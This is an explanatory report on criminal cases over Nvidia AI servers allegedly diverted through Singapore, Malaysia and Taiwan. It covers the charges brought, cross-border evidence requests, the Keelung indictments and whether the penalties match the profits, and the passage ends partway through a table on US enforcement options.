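The case began with an anonymous tip, which Shanmugam said did not come from any government. On 26 February 2025, officers raided 22 locations across Singapore, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The Sun Malaysia's *Singapore charges 3 for fraud reportedly linked to Nvidia chips* reports that police and customs arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei and Aaron Woon worked for Aperia, a group of technology companies. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly controlled a company named Luxuriate Your Life.

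Shanmugam told reporters the following week that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there, and said only that they "may contain Nvidia chips". Singapore had asked the United States for the suppliers' documents and Malaysia for records of any onward shipment. He said the final charges would depend on what the two governments provided.

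A day later, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to The Star's *Govt to determine any laws breached in alleged shipment* (2025). Malaysia's chip permit rule was still four months away, so an honestly declared shipment out of the country might have been legal there.

At a bail hearing in March, prosecutors valued the transactions involving Wei and Woon at about US$250 million and those involving Li at US$140 million (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). These amounts, about US$390 million in total, are transaction values, not profit. Prosecutors wanted bail conditions to keep Li away from the airport and the land crossing to Malaysia. In May they asked for another 12 weeks because the case was complex, and the judge gave them eight (The Star, 2025, *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case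 in Singapore*).

Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, on 2 April 2026. She allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). By then the investigation covered 22 people and companies.

In July, prosecutors charged companies for the first time, bringing charges against Luxuriate Your Life and three companies in the Aperia group. They also added money-laundering charges and named Asus as a third supplier that the Aperia executives had allegedly deceived, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

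The most recent charges came on 13 November 2026, against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies where he was a key officer, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Police said the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*. Prosecutors allege the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of fraud. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The cases against the other four people were also still pending, 21 months after the raids.

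#### Why the suppliers are the alleged victims

Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly sent suppliers an "end-use/end-user certification form" naming an Aperia company as the end user, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase*. Prosecutors say the form defrauded suppliers, which might have refused the sale if they had known the real customer. Li allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

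Shanmugam also said in March 2025 that customs documents might have misstated the servers' final destination. The fraud charges that police have announced concern statements to suppliers about the end user, which are much easier to disprove from Singapore. Prosecutors can show that Aperia was not the end user by pointing to its sales to somebody else, wherever the servers are now. They would have to trace the servers out of Malaysia to prove that a declared destination was false.

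The alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global are therefore important evidence as well as the basis for new charges. Prosecutors would need to match the servers in those sales to the ones on Aperia's forms, which they could do with serial numbers. They would also need to show that the executives knew the forms were false. Whether Li was an employee is simpler to establish, and Singapore company and payroll records may be enough.

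The Singapore case doesn't depend on proving which chips were inside the servers, because a false statement about the end user would be false whatever they contained. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the 917 servers were worth more than US$100 million, which averages at least US$109,000 each. An eight-chip H100 server costs about US$300,000, so some of these servers may have had fewer chips, cheaper ones or none.

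Police can also trace the proceeds from within Singapore, using bank and property records that can show who profited but not where the servers went. Prosecutors allege that Wei put about S$38 million (US$29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million bungalow, which police have barred him from selling.

Wei denies wrongdoing, and his lawyers call the charges "misconceived". They have also asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and say the deals had to comply with several countries' rules, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Changing export rules would be a poor excuse for naming the wrong end user, but the defence might argue that the term "end user" was unclear. A cloud company that keeps servers and rents them to customers could reasonably call itself the end user, though this would be much harder to argue if it had sold the servers.

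### The Megaspeed investigation

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gave its account of the Megaspeed investigation in a statement on 12 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports the statement in detail. Police wanted to know whether servers had left Malaysia for another country, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore.

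The US Commerce Department had opened its own inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Singapore says it first learned of the US interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a post-shipment check at Megaspeed. By then, both governments had been investigating the company at the same time for four months.

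On the day of the check, Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive who lived in Hong Kong, and impounded her passport to keep her available. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport on 26 February and she left the same day. Police gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, because they believed she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Singapore also barred her from returning.

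The lack of evidence may mean that Huang had nothing to do with any false declaration. She left Megaspeed's board in November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, so other people may have approved many of the documents. Another possibility is that the evidence was abroad. The ministry said police could not rely on the companies' own declarations and had to check them against records in the countries the servers came from and went to.

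The prosecutors' approach to Aperia may not work against Megaspeed, which rents out computing power and so could truthfully have told a supplier that it would operate the servers itself. Nobody has publicly alleged a series of sales to another company in Singapore. Police would probably have to show that servers had left Megaspeed's sites, but the company has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where Singapore police have no power to count servers.

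Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Singapore could ask another country to extradite them, but it would normally have to charge them first, and it may need the missing evidence to do so.

#### The dispute over Supermicro's records

Singapore's main complaint is about Supermicro, which the ministry said had provided "limited cooperation". Police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help with the company at a meeting in July 2025. From September, police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry said that by November 2026 Singapore had received little information or assistance.

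Supermicro says it has engaged with all of Singapore's requests and volunteered information, and that Megaspeed has never been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can respond to every request without handing over everything the police want. A server can also reach a buyer through a reseller without the manufacturer dealing with that buyer, which may be why US investigators asked Nvidia about indirect sales too. Singapore may also want the records for the Aperia and Li cases, in which Supermicro is an alleged victim.

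Supermicro is in a more awkward position than most fraud victims, who usually have good reason to help the police. US prosecutors have charged its co-founder over other servers, though they have not charged the company. Its lawyers may worry that documents given to Singapore could reach those prosecutors.

Where a supplier keeps its records may also affect what police can obtain. The certification forms went to Dell's Singapore branch but to Supermicro's business in Taiwan. Singapore police can order a local branch to produce documents. Supermicro also has a Singapore office, but a Straits Times reporter who visited found one employee in a room with eight chairs. If the sales files are in Taiwan or California, an order served on that office may produce few documents.

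Supermicro has described much closer cooperation with Taiwan. It said it "worked closely" with authorities there on a case in which they arrested three people and seized 50 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro says it assisted Taiwanese authorities in server smuggling bust*. Supermicro had sold the servers to an authorised reseller, and it said manufacturers can't always directly control later resales. Full access to its files might therefore give Singapore only the first buyer's name.

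#### How US officials and Megaspeed have responded

US officials have not publicly explained why they gave so little help. When The Straits Times asked, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not respond, according to the newspaper's *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The Justice Department pointed to its own March announcement of the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate, saying that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information.

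One possible reason is that sharing evidence could have alerted the suspects. When Singapore was asking about Supermicro in 2025, US investigators were probably preparing the case that led to the March arrests. US law also restricts the release of evidence that prosecutors gather through a grand jury. But the need to avoid alerting suspects can't explain everything, because in April 2026, after the charges were public, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the United States had still not approached it to share information about any Singapore links to the case.

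Other US officials have praised Singapore. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said on 1 December that Singapore had a very strong record of working with US export officials, according to *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* in The Straits Times. He left questions about current investigations to the Commerce and Justice departments, which hold the information Singapore wants.

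Megaspeed says it takes US export law "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with BIS inspections. It first said in December 2025 that checks by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. However, the US criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, and BIS has since moved to put the company on its Entity List.

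Megaspeed has also hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census would have to find the roughly 50,000 processors that Nvidia reportedly could not account for. It would be most convincing if the firm gave the serial numbers to BIS, which could compare them with Nvidia's sales records and inspect a sample of the chips itself. The census could show which chips were missing, but even a full count would not show who had used the chips remotely.

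### Mutual legal assistance

When police need records that a foreign company won't hand over voluntarily, they can use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence from another for a criminal case. A request from Singapore to the United States would go roughly as follows:

1. Singapore police describe the suspected offence, the records they want and why the records matter.
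2. The Attorney-General's Chambers sends the request to the US Justice Department.
3. Lawyers there check that it meets the requirements of US law and assign it to a prosecutor.
4. The prosecutor obtains a court order or subpoena for the records, which the company can contest.
5. The company hands over the records with a statement that they are genuine, and the Justice Department sends them to Singapore.

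Each office that handles a request has its own cases, and vague requests are sent back for redrafting. In 2013 a panel advising President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests, and much longer for some. Server cases may need several requests, one after another, because the answer to one often reveals the next company to ask about. If servers passed through three resellers in three countries and each request took ten months, police would wait two and a half years to learn the last buyer's name.

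Informal contact is faster because it skips most of these steps. A Singapore detective can call an FBI agent, who can share what the FBI already knows if its rules allow. But the agent can't force Supermicro to hand over its files solely because a foreign police force asks. Information shared this way may also be inadmissible in court, where prosecutors usually need the original record and someone who can vouch for it.

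The ministry mentions a meeting and repeated requests, but does not say whether Singapore ever made a formal request for Supermicro's records. A formal request would be a stronger option, and Singapore can still make one if it has not done so. If it already has, the lack of results after more than a year is a more serious failure on the US side.

Singapore and the United States have long had a mutual assistance agreement for drug cases but no general treaty. US law nonetheless allows courts to help foreign prosecutors without one. Singapore and Malaysia both belong to a Southeast Asian treaty on mutual assistance, so Singapore can formally ask for Malaysian shipping and data-centre records. Singapore would have little chance of getting records from China, whose government has no interest in helping to expose breaches of controls aimed at it.

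Police in Singapore and the United States can work well together, but it can take a long time. They cooperated from August 2022 on the case of Wang Yunhe, whom US prosecutors accused of running a huge network of hijacked computers. Singapore police arrested him 21 months later, in May 2024, after a US extradition request, according to the Bangkok Post's *Singapore wealth flows face renewed scrutiny in superhacker case*. The United States needed that help for its own prosecution, whereas in the server cases Singapore is asking for help and US prosecutors have less to gain from answering quickly.

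### What a new arrangement with the United States could change

In November 2026 Singapore and the United States were discussing a way to share information about chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could facilitate US checks on companies there, as it had at Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A week later he said the two sides were trying to "work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

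Wong's wording suggests that information would flow mainly from Singapore to the United States. This could fill a gap in mutual legal assistance. Singapore generally gives formal help only if the conduct would also be a crime under its own law, and re-exporting a chip without a US licence is not in itself a crime there. An arrangement between export-control officials might let Singapore share trade records or organise a site visit without first finding a matching Singapore offence. BIS could then stop a suspicious buyer's next order even without enough evidence to prosecute.

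Singapore's own police might gain less. When reporters asked Wong whether the United States had done enough to help, he said of the information Singapore had requested that "not all of it was forthcoming". The two governments were still trying to establish who had used the chips Megaspeed bought. An arrangement that gives BIS faster access to Singapore files but leaves Singapore waiting for Supermicro's files would do little for the Singapore investigation.

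The two governments could promise to tell each other early about investigations into the same company, which would take little effort. If they had shared what they knew in February 2025, they could have planned the June check together and agreed on which records each would collect. US agencies would probably want exceptions for sensitive cases, and Megaspeed might have been one of them.

Singapore also has incomplete information to share. Wong said the government knows exactly how chips are deployed in data centres in Singapore but lacks full information on where chips that pass through the country end up. The missing records are mostly in Malaysia and other destination countries, and an agreement between Singapore and Washington wouldn't oblige those countries to provide them.

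Singapore could collect more information before servers leave. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said in November that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. He gave no details, but one option would be to require exporters of AI servers to file the serial numbers and the receiving data centre's address with their customs declarations. If police later received a tip, they could use these records to ask Malaysia to check whether the servers were at that address.

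## Choosing charges and penalties

The choice of charge determines what investigators have to prove, how much evidence they need from abroad and how long a sentence the court can impose. Malaysian customs opened its June airport case under the Strategic Trade Act, while Singapore charged people with defrauding the companies that sold them servers. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought the island's first known chip-smuggling case on charges of forgery and breach of trust.

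### Six possible charges

The table gives each charge under the law of one transit country. The maximums are for a single offence by an individual.

| Charge | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum penalty | Must the prosecutor show where the chips ended up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a strategic trade law (Malaysia, section 12) | The exporter gave no notice despite having reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction | 10 years and RM10 million | No, but the weapons link may depend on who the buyer was |
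| False customs declaration (Malaysia) | Something in the declaration was untrue | 5 years and RM500,000 | Only if the destination is the false part |
| Fraud by false representation (Singapore) | The accused dishonestly or fraudulently made a statement, knowing that it was or might be untrue or misleading | 20 years and a fine with no set limit | No |
| Forgery of a private document (Taiwan) | The accused made a document in somebody else's name without authority, in a way that could cause harm | 5 years | No |
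| Breach of trust (Taiwan) | Somebody managing another's affairs broke that duty for unlawful gain or to cause harm, and caused a loss | 5 years and NT$500,000 | Not strictly, but the loss may depend on it |
| Money laundering (Singapore) | The accused dealt with property, knowing or having reasonable grounds to believe that it came from crime | 10 years and S$500,000 | No, but there must have been an earlier crime |

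A strategic trade charge fits the conduct best because the offence is the unapproved export itself. If the law lists AI chips, a datasheet, a shipping record and the absence of a permit may be enough to convict. Malaysia has not listed them, so its prosecutors have to address the law's test for a link to weapons.

A false customs declaration is the easiest charge to prove. If a crate marked "computer components" holds complete servers, the officer who opened it can testify to that. Malaysia's Customs Act also rules out lack of intent to mislead as a defence. But the maximum fine of RM500,000 is about 1% of the declared value of the June shipment at Kuala Lumpur airport, and the person who signed may be a forwarder's clerk who copied the client's description.

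Prosecutors can bring money laundering charges against people who never signed a false form. If a buyer got servers from a manufacturer by fraud, the servers are proceeds of crime, and so is the money from reselling them. Singapore charged two companies that had acquired servers from Aperia on this basis. The charges fail if the court finds no fraud, because the servers and money are then not proceeds of crime.

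### Why Singapore charges fraud on the seller

The fraud offence is in section 424A of Singapore's Penal Code. "Fraudulently" there means intending to deceive somebody in order to gain an advantage or cause a detriment. Take the Singapore company in the earlier example, which ordered twenty servers and told the supplier that it would use them itself. The prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. the company's director gave the supplier a form naming the company as the end user
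2. the form was false, because the company had already agreed to sell the servers to somebody else
3. the director knew this
4. the director meant the supplier to believe the form and release the servers

As in the Aperia case, the prosecutor does not have to identify or trace the chips. It also doesn't matter whether the sale needed a US licence. US law is relevant only because it explains why the supplier asked about the end user.

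A fraud charge can succeed where no domestic export offence applies, because a false statement made in Singapore can be an offence in itself, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025). The government can say that it is protecting a seller from a lying customer, whatever the goods are.

The prosecutor does not have to prove a loss on this charge, so the defence could not defeat it by arguing that the supplier received its full price and nobody was harmed. The prosecutor also does not strictly have to prove that the supplier believed the lie. Parliament added section 424A in 2019 partly because the older offence of cheating required proof that a victim had been deceived.

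In practice the case still depends heavily on the supplier having been deceived. If the sales manager who took the form knew the servers were going elsewhere, and the buyer knew that he knew, it is hard to argue that the buyer was trying to deceive him. The prosecutor would need to find someone else at the supplier whom the buyer was trying to deceive with the form.

It also helps prosecutors if the seller clearly cared about the buyer's answer. Bloomberg asked Nvidia about sales to companies that allegedly lacked the data-centre space for their orders. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity, "not a 'red flag' to be feared", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. A defence lawyer could use that reply to argue that a buyer's lie about data-centre space made no difference to the sale.

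### The Keelung case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced indictments involving 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 went to China. The authorities seized the other 56 servers in Taiwan. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

#### How Flying Tiger allegedly got the servers

The named end user was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that trades in servers. Its owner and president, two people surnamed Chen, allegedly began planning in February 2025 to resell AI servers through a company in Japan. They got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers by means that prosecutors have not identified.

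A whitelisted buyer still had to state who would use the servers and for what, according to *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, Nvidia's Taiwan branch and both parent companies then had to approve the sale, and the buyer could not resell the servers. For orders of eight or more servers, sales and technical staff from both companies also had to inspect the site.

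Prosecutors allege that a Supermicro sales manager surnamed Lin told Flying Tiger how the review worked, so it could prepare the right papers. Albatron, a distributor of Supermicro servers, placed the order and advanced the money, which kept Supermicro from checking where Flying Tiger's funds came from.

On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president allegedly signed a statement that his company was the end user of the servers and would install them in Taiwan, in space rented from Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator there. In the statement, the company also promised not to export the servers to parties under US sanctions and accepted that US export rules applied.

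Two days later, Lin and an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang went to Chief Telecom for the inspection with colleagues who, prosecutors say, knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger allegedly passed off a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease. The site also lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Nvidia's eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 130 machines of that kind would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. An inspector who compared that figure with the power supply in a real lease would have seen the shortfall.

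Chang allegedly knew about the quotation and the lack of space but told Nvidia that the inspection was complete. Supermicro then agreed to sell the 130 servers.

#### Where the servers went

According to the prosecutors' press release, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, 16 servers went directly from Taiwan to China, 50 went through Indonesia, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. Press reports differ on the route, and some mention only Indonesia and Japan.

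The direct shipment left on 20 January 2026, and the Indonesian ones followed over the next few weeks. The eight servers sent to Japan moved on to Hong Kong in April. One Chinese customer received 40 servers in all and another received 34.

The plan failed when the group tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan. Customs officers noticed something wrong and demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. The man handling the exports, surnamed Yu, allegedly made false attachments for the application by pasting together pages from Supermicro's website. The scheme was discovered before the trade authority had issued a permit.

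Customs was therefore able to stop the servers by asking for a permit, even though sending such servers to China was not yet a crime in Taiwan. The coast guard had come across Yu's export declarations by chance while investigating drug smuggling, according to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. Investigators searched homes and offices on 20 May and detained three men, then worked back up the supply chain to Supermicro and Albatron in June and to Nvidia in July.

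#### The charges and the sentences sought

Prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery over the servers, and a ninth in a related case about money taken from a distributor, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Reports of eight defendants and of nine are therefore both right. Prosecutors have not indicted Flying Tiger's owner, who is on the run.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Sentence sought |
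|---|---|---|
| Chang, manager at Nvidia | Hid the problems with the site and the buyer's money | 5 years |
| Lin, sales manager at Supermicro | Told Flying Tiger how to pass the review | 5 years |
| Wang, sales manager at Supermicro | Found out about the resale and took a share | 5 years |
| Wang, head of the trading company Long Wins | Found a Chinese buyer | 5 years |
| Chen, president of Flying Tiger | Signed the false end-user statement | 3 years |
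| Tsai, project manager at Chief Telecom | Helped to make the rented space look real | 3 years |
| Yu, head of a customs clearance company | Exported the servers and faked the permit papers | 18 months |
| Lu, chief executive of Albatron | Advanced the money and introduced a Chinese buyer | Leniency, because he confessed |

The maximum sentence for these offences is five years. The prosecutors called Chang the core figure in getting the chips released and said he had tried to shift the blame.

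The ninth defendant, Ho, runs an electronics company. He allegedly issued four false invoices for installation work his company never did, to move about NT$39 million (US$1.3 million) out of Albatron. Ho, Lin and Lu face a separate charge of aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, because Albatron's shares trade publicly. That offence carries three to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$10 million to NT$200 million. Lin and Lu could therefore get a longer sentence for taking money from a distributor than for helping to send 74 AI servers to China.

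#### What the companies and the defendants say

Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Supermicro of wrongdoing. Supermicro said it was cooperating and was "not a target" of the investigation, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Nvidia said in August that it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. By November it was defending its employee, telling Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". Its representatives had also told Taiwanese officials that they disagreed with the charges.

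The case is before the Keelung District Court, which has held two preparatory hearings to establish what the two sides dispute. At the first, in October, Chang said that the charges were based on a misunderstanding of his job and that many of the decisions were not his alone, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤*. Tsai denied guilt at the second, in November. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that he compared Chief Telecom to a landlord and said that customers in the industry often move their servers.

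### When the seller's own staff are accused

If the Keelung prosecutors had charged Flying Tiger's president with defrauding Supermicro, he could have argued that the company wasn't deceived, because one of its own sales managers had told him what to put in the papers.

The prosecutors would have had a good answer, because the sale also needed the agreement of people other than Lin and Chang at the two companies. The prosecutors say that the colleagues at the inspection knew nothing. A company can be deceived by a false form if the people who make its decisions believe it, even if the person who passes it along is in on the plan. Courts in Singapore would probably accept this too, because they generally don't treat a company as knowing what an employee hides from it while cheating it.

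A company's claim to be a victim of the scheme is weaker when more senior people took part in it. The company could hardly make that claim if its chief executive had knowingly approved the sale. At a small reseller where one person takes and approves orders, there might be nobody else to deceive.

#### How breach of trust changes the argument

A breach of trust charge lets a prosecutor use an insider's knowledge as part of the case. On the day of the indictments, the Taipei Times (2026) reported that prosecutors said the defendants were "fully aware" of the two companies' "rigorous internal control procedures". Lin's knowledge would help the buyer's defence in a fraud case, but in a breach of trust case it helps to show that Lin broke his duty to his employer.

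The outsiders owed no such duty to Nvidia or Supermicro, but Taiwan's Criminal Code allows a court to convict them if they committed the offence together with someone who owed that duty. If the court finds that the insiders, Chang and the two Supermicro managers, did nothing disloyal, the breach of trust charges against the outsiders should fail as well, leaving the forgery charges.

If the insiders were found innocent, however, the fraud case would be stronger, because outsiders would have deceived both companies. A prosecutor who is unsure what the insiders knew should therefore prepare both cases. Taiwanese courts can convict under a different article from the one in the indictment if the facts are the same. In Singapore, section 424A itself covers people who dishonestly abuse a position in which they are expected to safeguard somebody's financial interests, with the same 20-year maximum.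 Singapore could therefore charge a disloyal sales manager and a lying customer under one section.

The Keelung prosecutors did not charge fraud, even though Taiwanese law allows up to seven years in prison when three or more people commit it together. They may have doubted that a court would find that Supermicro had suffered a loss, since it had sold its servers at the price it set.

#### Whether Nvidia and Supermicro were harmed

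A breach of trust charge poses a similar difficulty, because the prosecutor must show harm to the employer. Taiwan's Supreme Court has read this as financial harm, including lost future gains. This is probably why the indictment lists falling share prices, compulsory customs inspections of the companies' exports, and compensation to customers for late deliveries.

Some of this harm came from the scheme's exposure, and the defence can argue that the sale itself brought both companies revenue. The prosecutors can reply that exposure was an obvious risk of breaking the rules. Their position would be stronger if Nvidia agreed that it had suffered, but an alleged victim says that the man accused of betraying it did not know about the diversion.

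Nvidia may be right about Chang, but it also has reasons to defend him. A conviction would mean that one of its own managers had got around its checks, which would be awkward in its dealings with BIS. The court can test Nvidia's view against documents. If messages show that Chang knew the lease was only a quotation, or that the money came from a Chinese company as prosecutors allege, the findings of an internal inquiry will carry little weight.

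#### What the forgery charges add

A forgery charge does not depend on anyone's loyalty. The pasted web pages are the clearest example because Yu allegedly made them look like Supermicro's own material.

The end-user statement is less clearly a forgery, because Flying Tiger's president signed it in his own company's name. It comes from the company it names, even if its contents are false. Taiwanese law usually treats that as a false entry in a business record, which carries a maximum sentence of three years. When prosecutors first sought to detain three of the men in May, they suspected them of this offence and of using forged official documents, according to 林 (2026), in *狂撈5.6億！搭載輝達高階晶片AI伺服器偷賣中國 3人收押禁見*. A prosecutor who charges forgery therefore needs to find out who made each document and which of its statements are untrue.

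### Charging the companies

No company is a defendant in the Keelung case. Taiwan's Criminal Code applies to people, and prosecutors can charge a company only under a statute that specifically allows it. Such statutes often set low fines. In *刑事判決 113年度審易字第4973號*, the New Taipei District Court fined a technology company NT$200,000, or less than US$7,000, for doing business in violation of the act on relations with mainland China, and gave the company's head a suspended sentence of three months.

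The Foreign Trade Act allows fines on companies, so prosecutors could use it against a company like Flying Tiger once Taiwan lists AI servers, but the fine could not exceed NT$1.5 million.

Singapore can charge companies under its Penal Code, and it has charged six in the server cases. A company can't go to prison, so the fine matters more. For money laundering, the maximum fine for a company is S$1 million or twice the value of the proceeds, whichever is higher. Superphi and NJ Global allegedly acquired a reported US$100 million or more of servers, and the maximum fine on that amount could exceed US$200 million. Collecting it could be hard, because a trading company may own little by the time a court convicts it.

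Charging a company can be worthwhile even when it has almost no assets. A conviction gives suppliers and banks a reason to refuse to deal with it, and a company, unlike its owner, cannot leave the country to avoid prosecution. But the owner can set up another company, so prosecutors also need to charge the people behind the first one.

### Taking the proceeds and the servers

Courts can also confiscate the proceeds of a crime, so the penalty does not depend on fines alone. The Keelung prosecutors put the proceeds from the 74 servers at US$21,205,531, or about US$287,000 a server, after subtracting what the group paid for them.

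The court could take more than this profit. According to the official explanation of Taiwan's 2015 rewrite of its confiscation rules, courts should not deduct an offender's costs. In May, prosecutors estimated the servers' market value at roughly NT$10 million each (about US$330,000). If Flying Tiger paid that much for each of the 74 servers, it sold them for about US$46 million in total, and the court could in principle order it to hand over the whole amount.

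Smugglers often keep money in a company's account instead of their own. The Taoyuan District Court's *刑事裁定 111年度重易字第1號*, a ruling in an unrelated breach of trust case, explains when a Taiwanese court must confiscate proceeds from a company that did not commit the crime. It must do so if the company:

- knew that the money came from somebody else's illegal act
- received it for nothing or for a clearly inadequate price
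- received it because the offender was acting on the company's behalf

Meeting any one of these conditions is enough. Flying Tiger would probably meet the last one if the proceeds went into its accounts, since the two Chens ran its business. Flying Tiger can ask to take part in the proceedings and defend its property. Supermicro also received money because of the alleged scheme, but it supplied servers in return, and prosecutors can hardly confiscate its revenue while calling it a victim.

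Authorities can confiscate only the assets they can reach. Focus Taiwan reports that the missing owner received the proceeds, and if he moved them abroad, Taiwan may recover little through a confiscation order. Prosecutors are more likely to recover proceeds if they freeze accounts and property on the day of the first searches. Singapore did something similar when it barred Aperia's chief executive from selling his bungalow.

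The seized servers are easier to keep. At NT$10 million each, the 56 servers in Taiwan are worth nearly US$19 million, so losing them would wipe out most of the alleged profit on the other 74. But the smugglers might not bear the loss, because Albatron advanced money for the order and a Chinese customer may have paid a deposit. Before keeping the servers, the court would have to decide who owns them and whether the owner took part in the crime.

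### Guilty pleas

A smuggling case often depends on what people knew, and another member of the group may be the best witness to that. Lu has confessed and cooperated, and he dealt with both the money and the buyers, so he may be able to say whether Chang knew that the funds came from China. But Lu also has a motive to blame others, and Taiwanese law does not let a court convict on a co-defendant's confession alone, so prosecutors still need messages or bank records to support what he says.

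Taiwan rewards confessions in several ways. After a confession, a court can skip the ordinary trial if the sentence is light. The Keelung District Court's *刑事簡易判決 114年度基簡字第447號* used this route to give two men in a procurement fraud case suspended sentences of three months. Prosecutors can also negotiate a sentence of up to two years, but not for an offence with a minimum sentence of three years, so they could make a deal with Lu over the servers but not over the money from Albatron. For the Albatron charge, he would have to rely on a rule that reduces the sentence of anyone who confesses during the investigation and hands over all the proceeds.

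Singapore's sentencing guidelines allow a reduction of up to 30% for an early guilty plea, and prosecutors can agree to drop or reduce charges. They can offer more leniency than Taiwanese prosecutors because fraud carries a maximum of 20 years. None of the five people charged in Singapore has pleaded guilty so far. In the US case over Supermicro servers, an alleged go-between pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*.

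Prosecutors usually find a deal with a freight forwarder more useful than a deal with an organiser, because the forwarder knows the route and has less to lose by talking. If they give the organiser a light sentence in return for evidence against junior staff, the person who profited most receives the lightest punishment.

### Whether the penalties match the profits

The maximum fine for breach of trust in Taiwan is NT$500,000 (about US$17,000). That is less than 0.1% of the alleged profit in the Keelung case, so any real deterrent has to come from prison and confiscation.

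Prison is a heavy penalty for the employees. The two Supermicro managers allegedly earned bonuses of about US$63,000 and US$84,000 on the order, and each could spend five years in prison and lose a well-paid career. Lu expected a bonus of NT$6 million but received about NT$160,000. Even a modest chance of conviction should deter someone in their position, if they know that prosecutors bring such cases.

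The calculation is different for an owner who makes US$21 million and leaves before the police arrive. Even if he came back and served the full five years, he would have made more than US$4 million for each year in prison, provided he had hidden the money well enough to keep it. Raising the maximum sentence would make little difference as long as he stays abroad.

Singapore's penalties fit the sums involved better, because a judge can set the fraud fine to suit the case and impose a much longer prison term. But these are maximums, and first offenders rarely get sentences close to them. No court in Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan has yet sentenced anyone in the cases described here, so smugglers there still don't know what sentence to expect if convicted.

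## Working with US investigators and prosecutors

A breach of the US chip controls carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. But US agents can't arrest suspects or open crates in Malaysia. Once the chips are abroad, US authorities have four main options, and each requires something different from the transit country.

| Measure | What the transit country has to do | How long it takes |
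|---|---|---|
| Charge somebody who is in the United States | Often nothing, if the sale and payments left records in the US | From about six months to several years |
| Ask for extradition | Arrest the suspect, hold a court hearing and approve the transfer | Often more than a year if the suspect fights it |
| Carry out an end-use check | Allow US officials to visit | A day or so on site, but often months after delivery |
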